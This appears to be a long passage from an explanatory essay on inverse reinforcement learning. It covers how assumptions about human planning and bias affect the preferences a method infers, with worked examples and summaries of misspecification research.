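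The language models did much better at interpreting choices. Liu and colleagues gave them the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, even though it was poor at predicting such choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match people's expectation that others will be rational rather than people's actual behaviour.

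Some behaviour counted as irrational may not be a mistake. A person who takes a guaranteed $4 over an even chance of $10 gives up $1 in expected value, but a judge could treat her caution as part of her reward function, as with Allais's gambles. The models would still have predicted her choice badly, but the error would be in their account of what she wants.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of experiments on economic and financial decisions across several families of language models. More advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own decisions rather than their predictions about people, so they don't retest Liu and colleagues' result. A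 news item by Priyadarshini, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, reports a study that found the same overestimate in strategic situations.

Other researchers have combined language models with inverse planning. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ying and colleagues (2023) and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) that draws inferences from what people say as well as what they do. In its simplest form, such a combination adds one term to Bayes' rule:

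P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose Yusuf calls out "I'm starving" as he sets off along the canal. A language model might estimate that he would say this with probability 0.2 if he were going to the café and 0.02 if he were going to the library. Without any correction for his habits, Clara's figures were 0.084 for the café and 0.264 for the library. Multiplying each figure by the matching probability gives 0.0168 and 0.0053, so the probability that he is going to the café is now 76 per cent.

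In this arrangement, the planner remains a separate part of the program, so engineers can change β or add Yusuf's fondness for the canal and see how the answer changes. This is harder when a language model makes the whole inference. But the language model still supplies the probability of his words, and its estimate could be wrong if it gives low probability to anything that doesn't suit the speaker's goals.

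### Readers and planners

A model can describe perfectly how people read one another's actions and still be wrong about how people act. If observers wrongly conclude that a gym member who stays at home doesn't want exercise, a system that used their model of planning would make the same mistake.

Baker and colleagues raise this possibility in their maze paper. They compare it with everyday ideas about physics, in which people often expect a moving object to follow a path it doesn't take. People's picture of one another's planning may likewise be simpler than the planning itself. It may be fairly accurate for walking round obstacles, which people do well, and much less accurate for decisions about pensions or gambling.

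How closely people's interpretation of others' actions is related to their own planning depends on how they interpret those actions. On one account, they apply a theory that other people act rationally. On another, they imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own planning to work out what goal would have led them to act that way. Bayesian models fit both accounts equally well. To decide between them, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how observers plan their own routes, then testing whether inferring goals from actions with that same planning process predicts how they interpret someone else's route.

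Whether people read others by simulation or with a theory would affect who could serve as a judge. If they use simulation, people who plan differently will tend to interpret the same act differently, and a researcher who recruits judges with similar habits will find that they agree with each other but not with other people. If people use a theory, a woman who never gets to the gym herself could still be a good judge of why Yusuf doesn't.

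## What do inverse reinforcement learning methods assume about planning, and what does a wrong assumption cost?

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume either that people always choose the best action or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. When a person's errors are systematic, a method built on either assumption can infer that she wants the opposite of what she wants. This mistake matters a great deal if an assistant is going to act on her behalf, but it may not matter to an engineer who only needs a robot to copy an expert, because a wrong reward function can still produce a good copy.

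### From perfect planners to noisy ones

According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem for control systems in 1964 and solved the single-input case. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) put it in its modern form, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards.

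Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. A reward function fits this assumption if, in every state, no other action would have earned the agent more in the long run. Many reward functions fit, including one that is zero everywhere, because every action then earns the same. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they therefore required the reward function to have other properties too. One of their heuristics was to pick the reward function that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but it can make a mild preference look strong.

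A method that assumes the planner never errs also can't explain a driver who takes one wrong turn on her way home. Some later methods let the observed route score slightly below the best one, with a penalty for each shortfall. But a penalty alone doesn't specify how likely each error is, and a method needs those probabilities to weigh one piece of behaviour against another.

Boltzmann rationality supplies those probabilities. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The probability that the person takes this action is

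P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. If β is 0, she chooses at random. As β grows, she makes fewer errors, and in the limit she always takes the best action.

The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues (2008) instead describes someone who pursues reward while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, call this equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, while Skalse and Abate treat a later version of it as a separate planner. The two models give the same probabilities for a single choice but can give different ones for a sequence of choices. Suppose one street leads to a café worth 1 and another to three cafés worth 0.9 each. With β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational person judges each street by its best café and takes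 the second street 48 per cent of the time. A maximum entropy planner gives each café a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so it takes the second street 73 per cent of the time because that street has more cafés.

### A preference with the wrong sign

Elif would rather have soup for lunch than a sandwich. But the sandwiches are next to the canteen door, and on 80 per cent of days she picks one up before she reaches the soup. For two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

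Q(sandwich) − Q(soup) = (1/β) × ln(P(sandwich) / P(soup))

With β at 1, a method that uses this formula infers that a sandwich is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than soup. With β at 2, the figure is 0.69. A larger β makes the inferred difference smaller, but with any positive β the method infers that she prefers sandwiches. A negative β would reverse the answer, but it would also imply that Elif tends to choose whatever she likes least, which would be wrong about the rest of her life.

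Assuming perfect planning doesn't help either. A perfect planner would alternate between the two lunches only if she liked them equally, so the method would infer that Elif has no preference between them.

Suppose soup is really worth 1 more to her than a sandwich. Left alone, she loses 0.8 a day on average. An assistant that relies on the Boltzmann method will order her a sandwich every day and raise her loss to 1 a day. As with the daily smoker, the method predicts her behaviour perfectly, and more data won't correct its error.

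### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by inferring a person's biases and false beliefs together with her wants. Some of their agents multiply the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), which is called *hyperbolic discounting*. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 to the agent and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two sums are worth 3.23 and 3.44. The agent therefore plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

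In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her route is inefficient whatever she wanted. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Like the two gym members, Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated.

The program uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of wants, beliefs and biases. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she might instead have made her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop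 was closed.

In another example, an agent eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. The full model gives a 59 per cent probability that the agent prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them said that the agent preferred the café. This is the share of people who chose the café, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59 per cent, which is a degree of confidence. If everyone had been 59 per cent sure of the café and given the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it. Instead, people were split almost evenly, and a sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54 per cent from an even split.

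Two other experiments compared explanations of the walks. In one, 120 people first saw evidence that the agent liked the café and knew the area. They rated explanations highest when the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, some suggested that Alice didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open. The model also ranked temptation lower here, because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café is slightly more attractive than doughnuts, while the other explanations fit a wider range of values.

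A more flexible planner therefore gives a fairer list of explanations but doesn't show which one is right. Evans and colleagues also tested their program against human judges, who may be wrong about Alice. They called finding another standard a priority for later work.

### Worse than no inference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured what happens when a method assumes the wrong bias. They started from the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

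V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The planner picks the action with the best average result, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the next state, s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives a range of biased planners:

| Part changed | Person it describes |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Makes random errors (Boltzmann rationality) |
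| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudges her control over events, or is an optimist or pessimist |
| Rewards | Minds losses more than she enjoys gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Cares mainly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Is short-sighted, or discounts hyperbolically |

Chan and colleagues simulated these people because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. In 20 randomly generated environments, a program watched each simulated person and estimated which of 64 reward functions she had. They scored the program by its *log loss*, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the true reward function, so a lower score is better.

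When the program treated biased people as noisily rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Elif's lunches show how this can happen. Suppose a program starts with two equally likely possibilities, that soup is worth 1 more to her than a sandwich or that a sandwich is worth 1 more than soup. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β set at 1, each sandwich she chooses multiplies the odds that she prefers sandwiches by e, and each soup divides them by e. After ten lunches, eight of them sandwiches, the odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1. The program now gives a probability of 0.25 per cent to the truth, that she prefers soup, and its log loss has risen to 6.

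The same problem arises when a person plans only a few steps ahead. In a small grid world, she walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

### When a bias reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational one, if the program has the right model of her bias. In one simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they wanted to go fast, so merging didn't reveal their preference. When drivers planned only three or five steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

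| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column converts each average log loss back into a probability. The program learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver, but watching the most short-sighted one doubled the probability it assigned to the correct answer.

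In the random environments, given enough observed behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference easier than perfect rationality did. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about the reward function from rational behaviour but can identify it completely from biased behaviour. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

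This advantage depends on knowing the bias precisely, but avoiding the worst errors requires less precision. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, often still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. These simulated people each had one bias from a short list, while a real person may have several at once, including some that nobody has described.

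### Which errors a method can tolerate

Simulations cover only the biases that somebody thought to simulate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead worked out every error in the planner that a method can tolerate. Let f be the planner a method assumes and g the person's real one. The method observes the policy g(R) and finds a reward function R′ that explains it, so that f(R′) = g(R). They call f *robust* to g if four conditions hold:

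1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R), R′ is equivalent to R.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the method would succeed if its planner were correct.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. The two planners differ.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The results depend on which meaning we choose:

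| Assumed planner | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person might take any action and her most likely actions are exactly the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The condition for Boltzmann rationality has to hold in every state and for every reward function the person might have. Elif fails it because the lunch she is most likely to choose isn't the one she prefers. If she chose soup on 51 per cent of days, the method would correctly infer that she prefers it, but would estimate that preference as very weak.

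The stricter standard matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose Elif's canteen also sells salad, which she likes less than soup but more than sandwiches. She takes soup on 60 per cent of days, a sandwich on 30 per cent and salad on 10 per cent. The Boltzmann method correctly infers that she likes soup best, but it will recommend a sandwich when the soup runs out. A wrong β would not cause this error, because it multiplies all the inferred differences between options by the same number and leaves the order of the options unchanged.

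### Slightly wrong about the future

The methods in the table also need the right discount factor and the right account of what each action leads to. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a tiny error in either can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. In 2022, they had thought a small error would probably do little damage.

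The reason is that some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour. Take any number Φ(s) for each state and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A person who moves into state s′ gains γΦ(s′), but at the next step she loses Φ(s′), which is worth γΦ(s′) when discounted by one step. The two amounts cancel, so R and R′ lead to the same behaviour, and a method that assumes this γ can't tell them apart. Now suppose the method assumes a γ of 0.99 and the person's real figure is 0.98. For her, the amounts no longer cancel, and R′ contains an extra reward of

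(0.99 − 0.98) × Φ(s′)

every time she enters s′. If Φ is 1,000 for the library and zero everywhere else, the method can't rule out a reward function that gives her an extra 10 for each visit to the library. Φ can be as large as we like, so a smaller error in γ doesn't limit the damage.

Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where it ranks all policies the same way as the true one, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. If the assumed discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, a method that ignores potential shaping can't guarantee an error below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same limit applies if a method is slightly wrong about the effects of actions and responds only to each action's average reward.

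Skalse and Abate's fullest version of the theory also covers small errors in the observed policy. A method can tolerate such errors if and only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No planner that responds smoothly to rewards meets this condition under their measure of distance. For example, suppose soup is worth 0.01 more than a sandwich to one Boltzmann-rational person and 0.01 less to another. With β at 1, they choose soup 50.25 and 49.75 per cent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a small error in recording their choices would be enough to mistake one person for the other. This result is less worrying than the one about discounting, because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent and would lose only 0.01 by getting the wrong lunch.

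### A more hopeful bound

Hong and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, although their first theorem is discouraging. They represent a reward function by a set of numbers, θ, and measure how much two planners differ by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the planners give every action the same probability. The theorem applies to any set of observations, any assumed planner and any task with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. In each case, there is a possible human planner as close as we like to the assumed one, in every state and for every reward function, that still makes the method's squared error in θ more than half of the largest possible.

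Hong and colleagues prove this by inventing the person after seeing the data. She behaves almost exactly as the method assumes, except that she strongly favours the precise movements in the data, such as turning the wheel by 31.4159 degrees. The favoured ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect her overall behaviour, but they cover every movement in the data. The researchers think such a person is unlikely to exist.

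Their second theorem rules her out by requiring both planners to be *strongly log-concave*. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. The exact condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose steepness is set by a positive constant c. If the best-fitting θ is also unique, then

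average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the planners

The error is an average over the data sets the person might produce, and the divergence is an average over the states she visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error.

For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

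With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this comes to 500. A divergence of only about 0.6 between Elif's real lunches and those of a Boltzmann-rational person with her tastes and a β of 1 was enough to reverse her inferred preference. The formula therefore guarantees very little when people care about the distant future.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in three grid worlds, and people with a poor grasp of physics in a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, small errors in the assumed planner led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the assumed planner more like the players, the estimate of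 where the players were trying to land improved steadily.

This test was fairly easy, because the method had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the researchers had told the players to land there. They also improved the planner by mixing in more and more of the players' behaviour, which isn't possible when nobody knows the right planner. They pooled all ten players into a single policy, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for each player.

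### Why the results seem to conflict

The two groups allow different reward functions. In the discounting example, the misleading reward function contains values near 1,000. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a known limit and that only one θ fits best, which can exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate object that the best fit is rarely unique in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds, though Hong and colleagues admit that it doesn't hold in some simple navigation problems. Skalse and Abate's negative results can also fail to hold if we know enough about the reward function in advance. For instance, if only one event in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm.

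The two papers also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between the true and inferred values of θ. By this measure, doubling every reward is a large error, though it changes no decision, while reversing a very weak preference is a small one. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the doubling and treats the reversal as the worst possible error. An assistant needs a measure of how much the person would lose from an error, and neither scale is ideal for that.

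Elif's case shows that both conclusions can be true at once. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, except that being near the door makes sandwiches as tempting as if they were worth 2.39 more. Soup is worth 1 more to her, so the sandwich has a net advantage of 1.39, which gives the 80 per cent. A researcher might include only part of this temptation in the planner:

| Temptation included in the planner | Inferred value of soup minus sandwich | Lunch the assistant orders |
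|---|---|---|
| None | −1.39 | Sandwich |
| Half | −0.19 | Sandwich |
| Three quarters | 0.40 | Soup |
| All | 1.00 | Soup |

Every improvement in the planner brings the inferred value closer to the truth, as Hong and colleagues would hope. But the assistant keeps ordering sandwiches until the planner includes about 58 per cent of the temptation. At that point the remaining error becomes smaller than her preference for soup, as Skalse and Abate's condition requires. If soup were worth only 0.1 more to her than sandwiches and she still took sandwiches on 80 per cent of days, the planner would have to include about 93 per cent of the temptation.

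As with Nora's tea, the researcher can't find the right figure from Elif's lunches alone. Moving the sandwiches away from the door would help only if the researcher already believes that their position affects what Elif does but not what she wants.

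## Can a planner be learned from behaviour and from judgements of rationality?

Researchers can learn a planner from behaviour, but only if they already know something about what the person wants or how well she plans. For example, a researcher who knew how much Elif preferred soup could work out from her lunches how strongly the sandwiches by the door tempt her. People's judgements of rationality might supply such knowledge, but then the researcher has to decide how far to trust the judges.

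### Learning from known wants

Shah and colleagues give an example of what can happen when a program assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumed he overvalues short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete his draft so that he could write it again. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so the researchers tried to have a program learn the planner instead.

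Their planner was a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. If the program is given the rewards, it can adjust the network until its policies match the person's. It can then hold the trained network fixed and adjust the rewards instead. But if it adjusts both the network and the rewards from scratch, it can't distinguish someone who maximises R from someone who minimises −R.

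Assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks doesn't solve this problem, so Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions separately. The first is that we know what the person wants in some of the tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal. To apply the second, they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

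They tested the program on twelve simulated people in small grid worlds. One planned perfectly, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred wants, as a percentage of the maximum possible reward.

| What the program assumed | Average score | Correct predictions of the perfect planner's actions in new grid worlds |
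|---|---|---|
| The person plans perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Wants are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Neither known wants nor near-optimal planning | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The program in the last row predicted behaviour best, but the wants it inferred were almost worthless. A researcher who chose a planner by its predictions would have chosen the worst one for helping people.

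Both successful assumptions are normative, and neither is easy to apply to the gym member. A program that assumes she is close to optimal will tend to infer, as a Boltzmann model does, that she wants to stay at home. A researcher could use tasks where it is obvious what she wants, such as catching the train to work, but she may be much better at catching trains than at getting to the gym.

Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the network only approximated good planning. An exact calculation in place of the network scored 98.1 per cent for the perfect planner, compared with 86.9 for the program with known wants and 88.5 for the one that assumed near-optimal planning. The exact calculation also beat both programs for each of the five biased people without noise, even though it was slightly wrong about how they planned. It did much worse with most of the noisy ones. Shah and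 colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommend a compromise between learning biases and using known ones. Better networks than those of 2019 should reduce the inaccuracy, but they would still need one of the two assumptions.

### Choosing the wants and measuring the biases

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the researcher choose which parts of a description of a person to fix and which to infer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes the planner and infers the reward function. Jarrett and colleagues instead fixed the reward function and inferred three features of the planner: how reliably the person picks the best action, how optimistic she is about the world, and how readily she changes her beliefs.

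In the simulation, a doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill. Half of all patients are. Each test costs 1 and is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. After two positive tests the probability of illness is 84 per cent, and after three it is 93 per cent. An unbiased doctor waits for the third positive test, but two biased doctors tend to stop after the second. One thinks the tests reveal more than they do, while the other interprets them correctly but settles for less evidence.

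Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could not tell these two doctors apart. It estimated that one considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and the other 2.6 times, each give or take about 0.3. The true figure was 3.6 for both. It therefore attributed both doctors' haste to a lack of much concern about being wrong. When Jarrett and colleagues supplied the true reward function, their method could distinguish the two biases.

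They also applied the method to the records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. On their measure of optimism, where 0 is neutral, doctors scored 0.26 for patients overall, but less than 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for carriers of a genetic risk factor. These figures depend on a reward function that the researchers chose, which assigns −1 to a brain scan and 2.5 to becoming more than 90 per cent certain of a patient's condition. If doctors think certainty is worth more for some patients than for others, the method has to treat this difference in preference as a difference in bias.

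Jarrett and colleagues accept this limit and describe the inferred biases as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a claim about what happens in a doctor's head. This may be good enough for an audit, since a hospital is entitled to decide what its doctors should be trying to achieve. But an assistant can't decide what the gym member should want, because it is trying to find out what the member does want.

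### Stopping the search early

A Boltzmann-rational person makes worse errors less often, but the difficulty of finding the right answer doesn't affect how often she errs. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the way there is easy to find. When finding it takes a harder search, she settles for the blue star, even though the orange one is no further away. Neither her preferences nor the distance has changed, so a Boltzmann model can't explain the difference.

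Their model supposes that everyone uses the same search procedure but stops it at a different point. If b is how far a person searches before acting, the probability of an action is

P(action) = Σ P(b | person) × P(action | R, b)

where the sum runs over every possible value of b. This takes little extra computing time, because a program that has searched ten steps ahead has already searched one to nine steps ahead on the way.

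In a first test, the program observed five simulated people who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to its estimates of how much each exit was worth. Its account of what the simulated people wanted was therefore still partly wrong, even with the right kind of planner and nearly the right search depths. The test was also easy, because the same model had generated the behaviour.

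They then used records of real people playing chess and a game in which players describe colours to a partner. Their model predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models did, and its estimates of how far people searched correlated with the players' skill.

In chess, the normative assumption is that all the players want to win and search for moves in a known way. This is reasonable for most games. But if a strong player loses on purpose to cheer up her nephew, the program will infer that she didn't look far ahead. A similar assumption would be much less reasonable at the gym, where people may want quite different things.

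### Overlooking the ice

People can also plan badly because they fail to notice something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, describe a driver who plans using a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some of the objects on it. The probability that she uses a given picture is

P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the picture + bias)

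The first two terms describe a sensible use of limited attention. The bias term represents habits. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may ignore it.

Banerjee and colleagues tried this in a grid world where reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a parked car loses 100, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and ice makes the car slide sideways 40 per cent of the time. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then asked whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain her behaviour as a liking for ice. None of the bonuses they tried for driving on ice reproduced her behaviour. The best-fitting driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two icy patches, whereas the original driver crossed both about equally often.

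Their own method was fairly good at recovering 1,000 simulated drivers' habits around ice and cones, but less good for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that a driver will usually pay attention to one even if she has a habit of ignoring them, so the habit rarely affects her driving. Some of the most dangerous habits may therefore be the hardest to detect. In a more realistic simulator based on ten real road scenes, the method needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each simulated driver.

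Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they knew the drivers' reward function, and they listed the possible biases in advance. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers. They also assume that people use their attention sensibly, apart from the listed biases. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more ambitious version of this idea, in which many human biases would turn out to be the best use of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult to work out, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't.

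### What a verdict adds

An assistant to Ruth, who goes to the gym four times a month, has no known reward function to start from. It could ask other people whether her behaviour is rational. Let J be a judge's verdict. Bayes' rule then gives

P(p, R | π, J) ∝ P(π | p, R) × P(J | p, R) × P(p, R)

The first term on the right measures how well the decomposition fits Ruth's behaviour. The middle term is the probability that a judge would give this verdict if the decomposition were true, and the last term is how likely the decomposition seemed beforehand.

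The formula assumes that, once we know Ruth's planner and reward function, her behaviour doesn't help us predict the judge's verdict. This is harmless if the judge knows her whole policy and her planner is deterministic, because p and R then determine π. But real judges see only a few evenings, and how those evenings turn out can affect their verdicts. If Ruth stays at home on the night a burst pipe closes the gym, a judge may call her sensible. The formula would then count her luck as evidence that she plans well.

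Suppose only two decompositions are possible. Either Ruth wants exercise and plans badly, or she wants evenings at home and plans well. Both fit her behaviour perfectly, so the first term is 1 for each and makes no difference. We give each a prior probability of 0.5. We also assume the judges are 80 per cent reliable, meaning that they call a bad planner irrational, and a good planner rational, 80 per cent of the time.

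If one judge calls Ruth irrational, the probability that she plans badly is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If a second judge calls her rational, it becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

and we are back where we started.

### Seven judges against three

Each verdict of "irrational" multiplies the odds that Ruth plans badly by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each verdict of "rational" divides them by 4. If seven judges call her irrational and three call her rational, the odds are

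4⁷ / 4³ = 4⁴ = 256 to 1

and the probability that she plans badly is 256/257, or 0.996. Three judges out of ten disagree, yet the assistant is almost certain and has little reason to ask Ruth herself.

This happens because the result depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides. A panel that split 52 to 48 would also give 0.996, and the 17-to-12 split over Allais's gambles would give 0.999 in favour of Allais. But if 100 judges were independent and 80 per cent reliable, a split of 52 to 48 in favour of the truth would occur only about once in four billion panels. Such a close vote is excellent evidence that the judges are less reliable than we assumed, and a formula that fixes their reliability at 80 per cent leaves out this evidence.

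Multiplying the odds in this way also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. If all seven who called Ruth irrational had repeated what one friend told them, their verdicts would count as only one. The odds would then be 4 to 4³, or 1 to 16, and the probability that she plans badly would fall from 0.996 to 0.06. Judges who have never met may still make the same mistakes if they grew up with the same ideas about exercise.

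### How reliable are the judges?

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 80 per cent:

| Reliability of each judge | Probability that Ruth plans badly, after a 7–3 vote |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.996 |

A researcher could measure the judges' reliability directly only by comparing their verdicts with how well people actually plan. Ruth's behaviour doesn't reveal how well she plans, because both decompositions predict the same visits to the gym, however reliable the judges are.

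Comparing judges with one another helps a little. If two independent judges each have reliability r, they agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

This comes to 0.68 whether r is 0.8 or 0.2, because judges who are usually wrong agree with each other as often as judges who are usually right. The verdicts on Ruth therefore fit two accounts equally well: she plans badly and the judges are usually right, or she plans well and the judges are usually wrong. This is the same difficulty as with Nora and her tea. And if the judges share a prejudice, they will agree more often without being any more reliable.

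A researcher can avoid this problem only by assuming that the judges do better than chance. Most people would accept this, but it is a normative assumption. Suppose she assumes that all the judges are equally reliable and that every reliability between 50 and 100 per cent is equally likely. A 7–3 vote then gives a probability of 0.89 that Ruth plans badly, and a 52–48 vote gives only 0.65. These results are much more sensible than 0.996 for both, though she is still assuming that the judges make their mistakes independently. If she instead treated every reliability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, her probability would stay at 0.5 whatever the vote.

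Judgements of rationality also can't distinguish between two accounts that both make Ruth irrational. In an anti-greedy account, she dislikes whatever she does, so she would rather be at home whenever she goes to the gym. A judgement that she is irrational supports this strange account as much as the one in which she wants exercise. The researcher therefore also has to ask the judges what Ruth wants.

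Judges' answers could replace the known wants in Shah and colleagues' experiment. But all 7,000 of those sets of wants were correct, and judges who were right 80 per cent of the time would get about 1,400 wrong.

### Reading Alice's algorithm

Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is about what we can learn from a policy. Two people with the same policy might reach their decisions in different ways, so we could also look at how a person decides. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game between Alice and Bob (not the Alice and Bob of earlier examples). Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

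Alice calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, in which case she calls because his confidence convinces her that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, so her call doesn't show which one she has. But the two versions of Alice could be running different algorithms:

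| | Alice who wants money | Alice who wants to lose to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if that chance is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Someone who could read the algorithm would apparently know at once what Alice wanted.

An obvious reply is that we could watch Alice play more hands. If she folded when she knew that Bob had nothing, we would conclude that she wasn't after his money. Armstrong acknowledges this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, which is why he goes on to consider an Alice who isn't human. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret another human. Here, for example, we assume that Alice doesn't fold winning hands by mistake.

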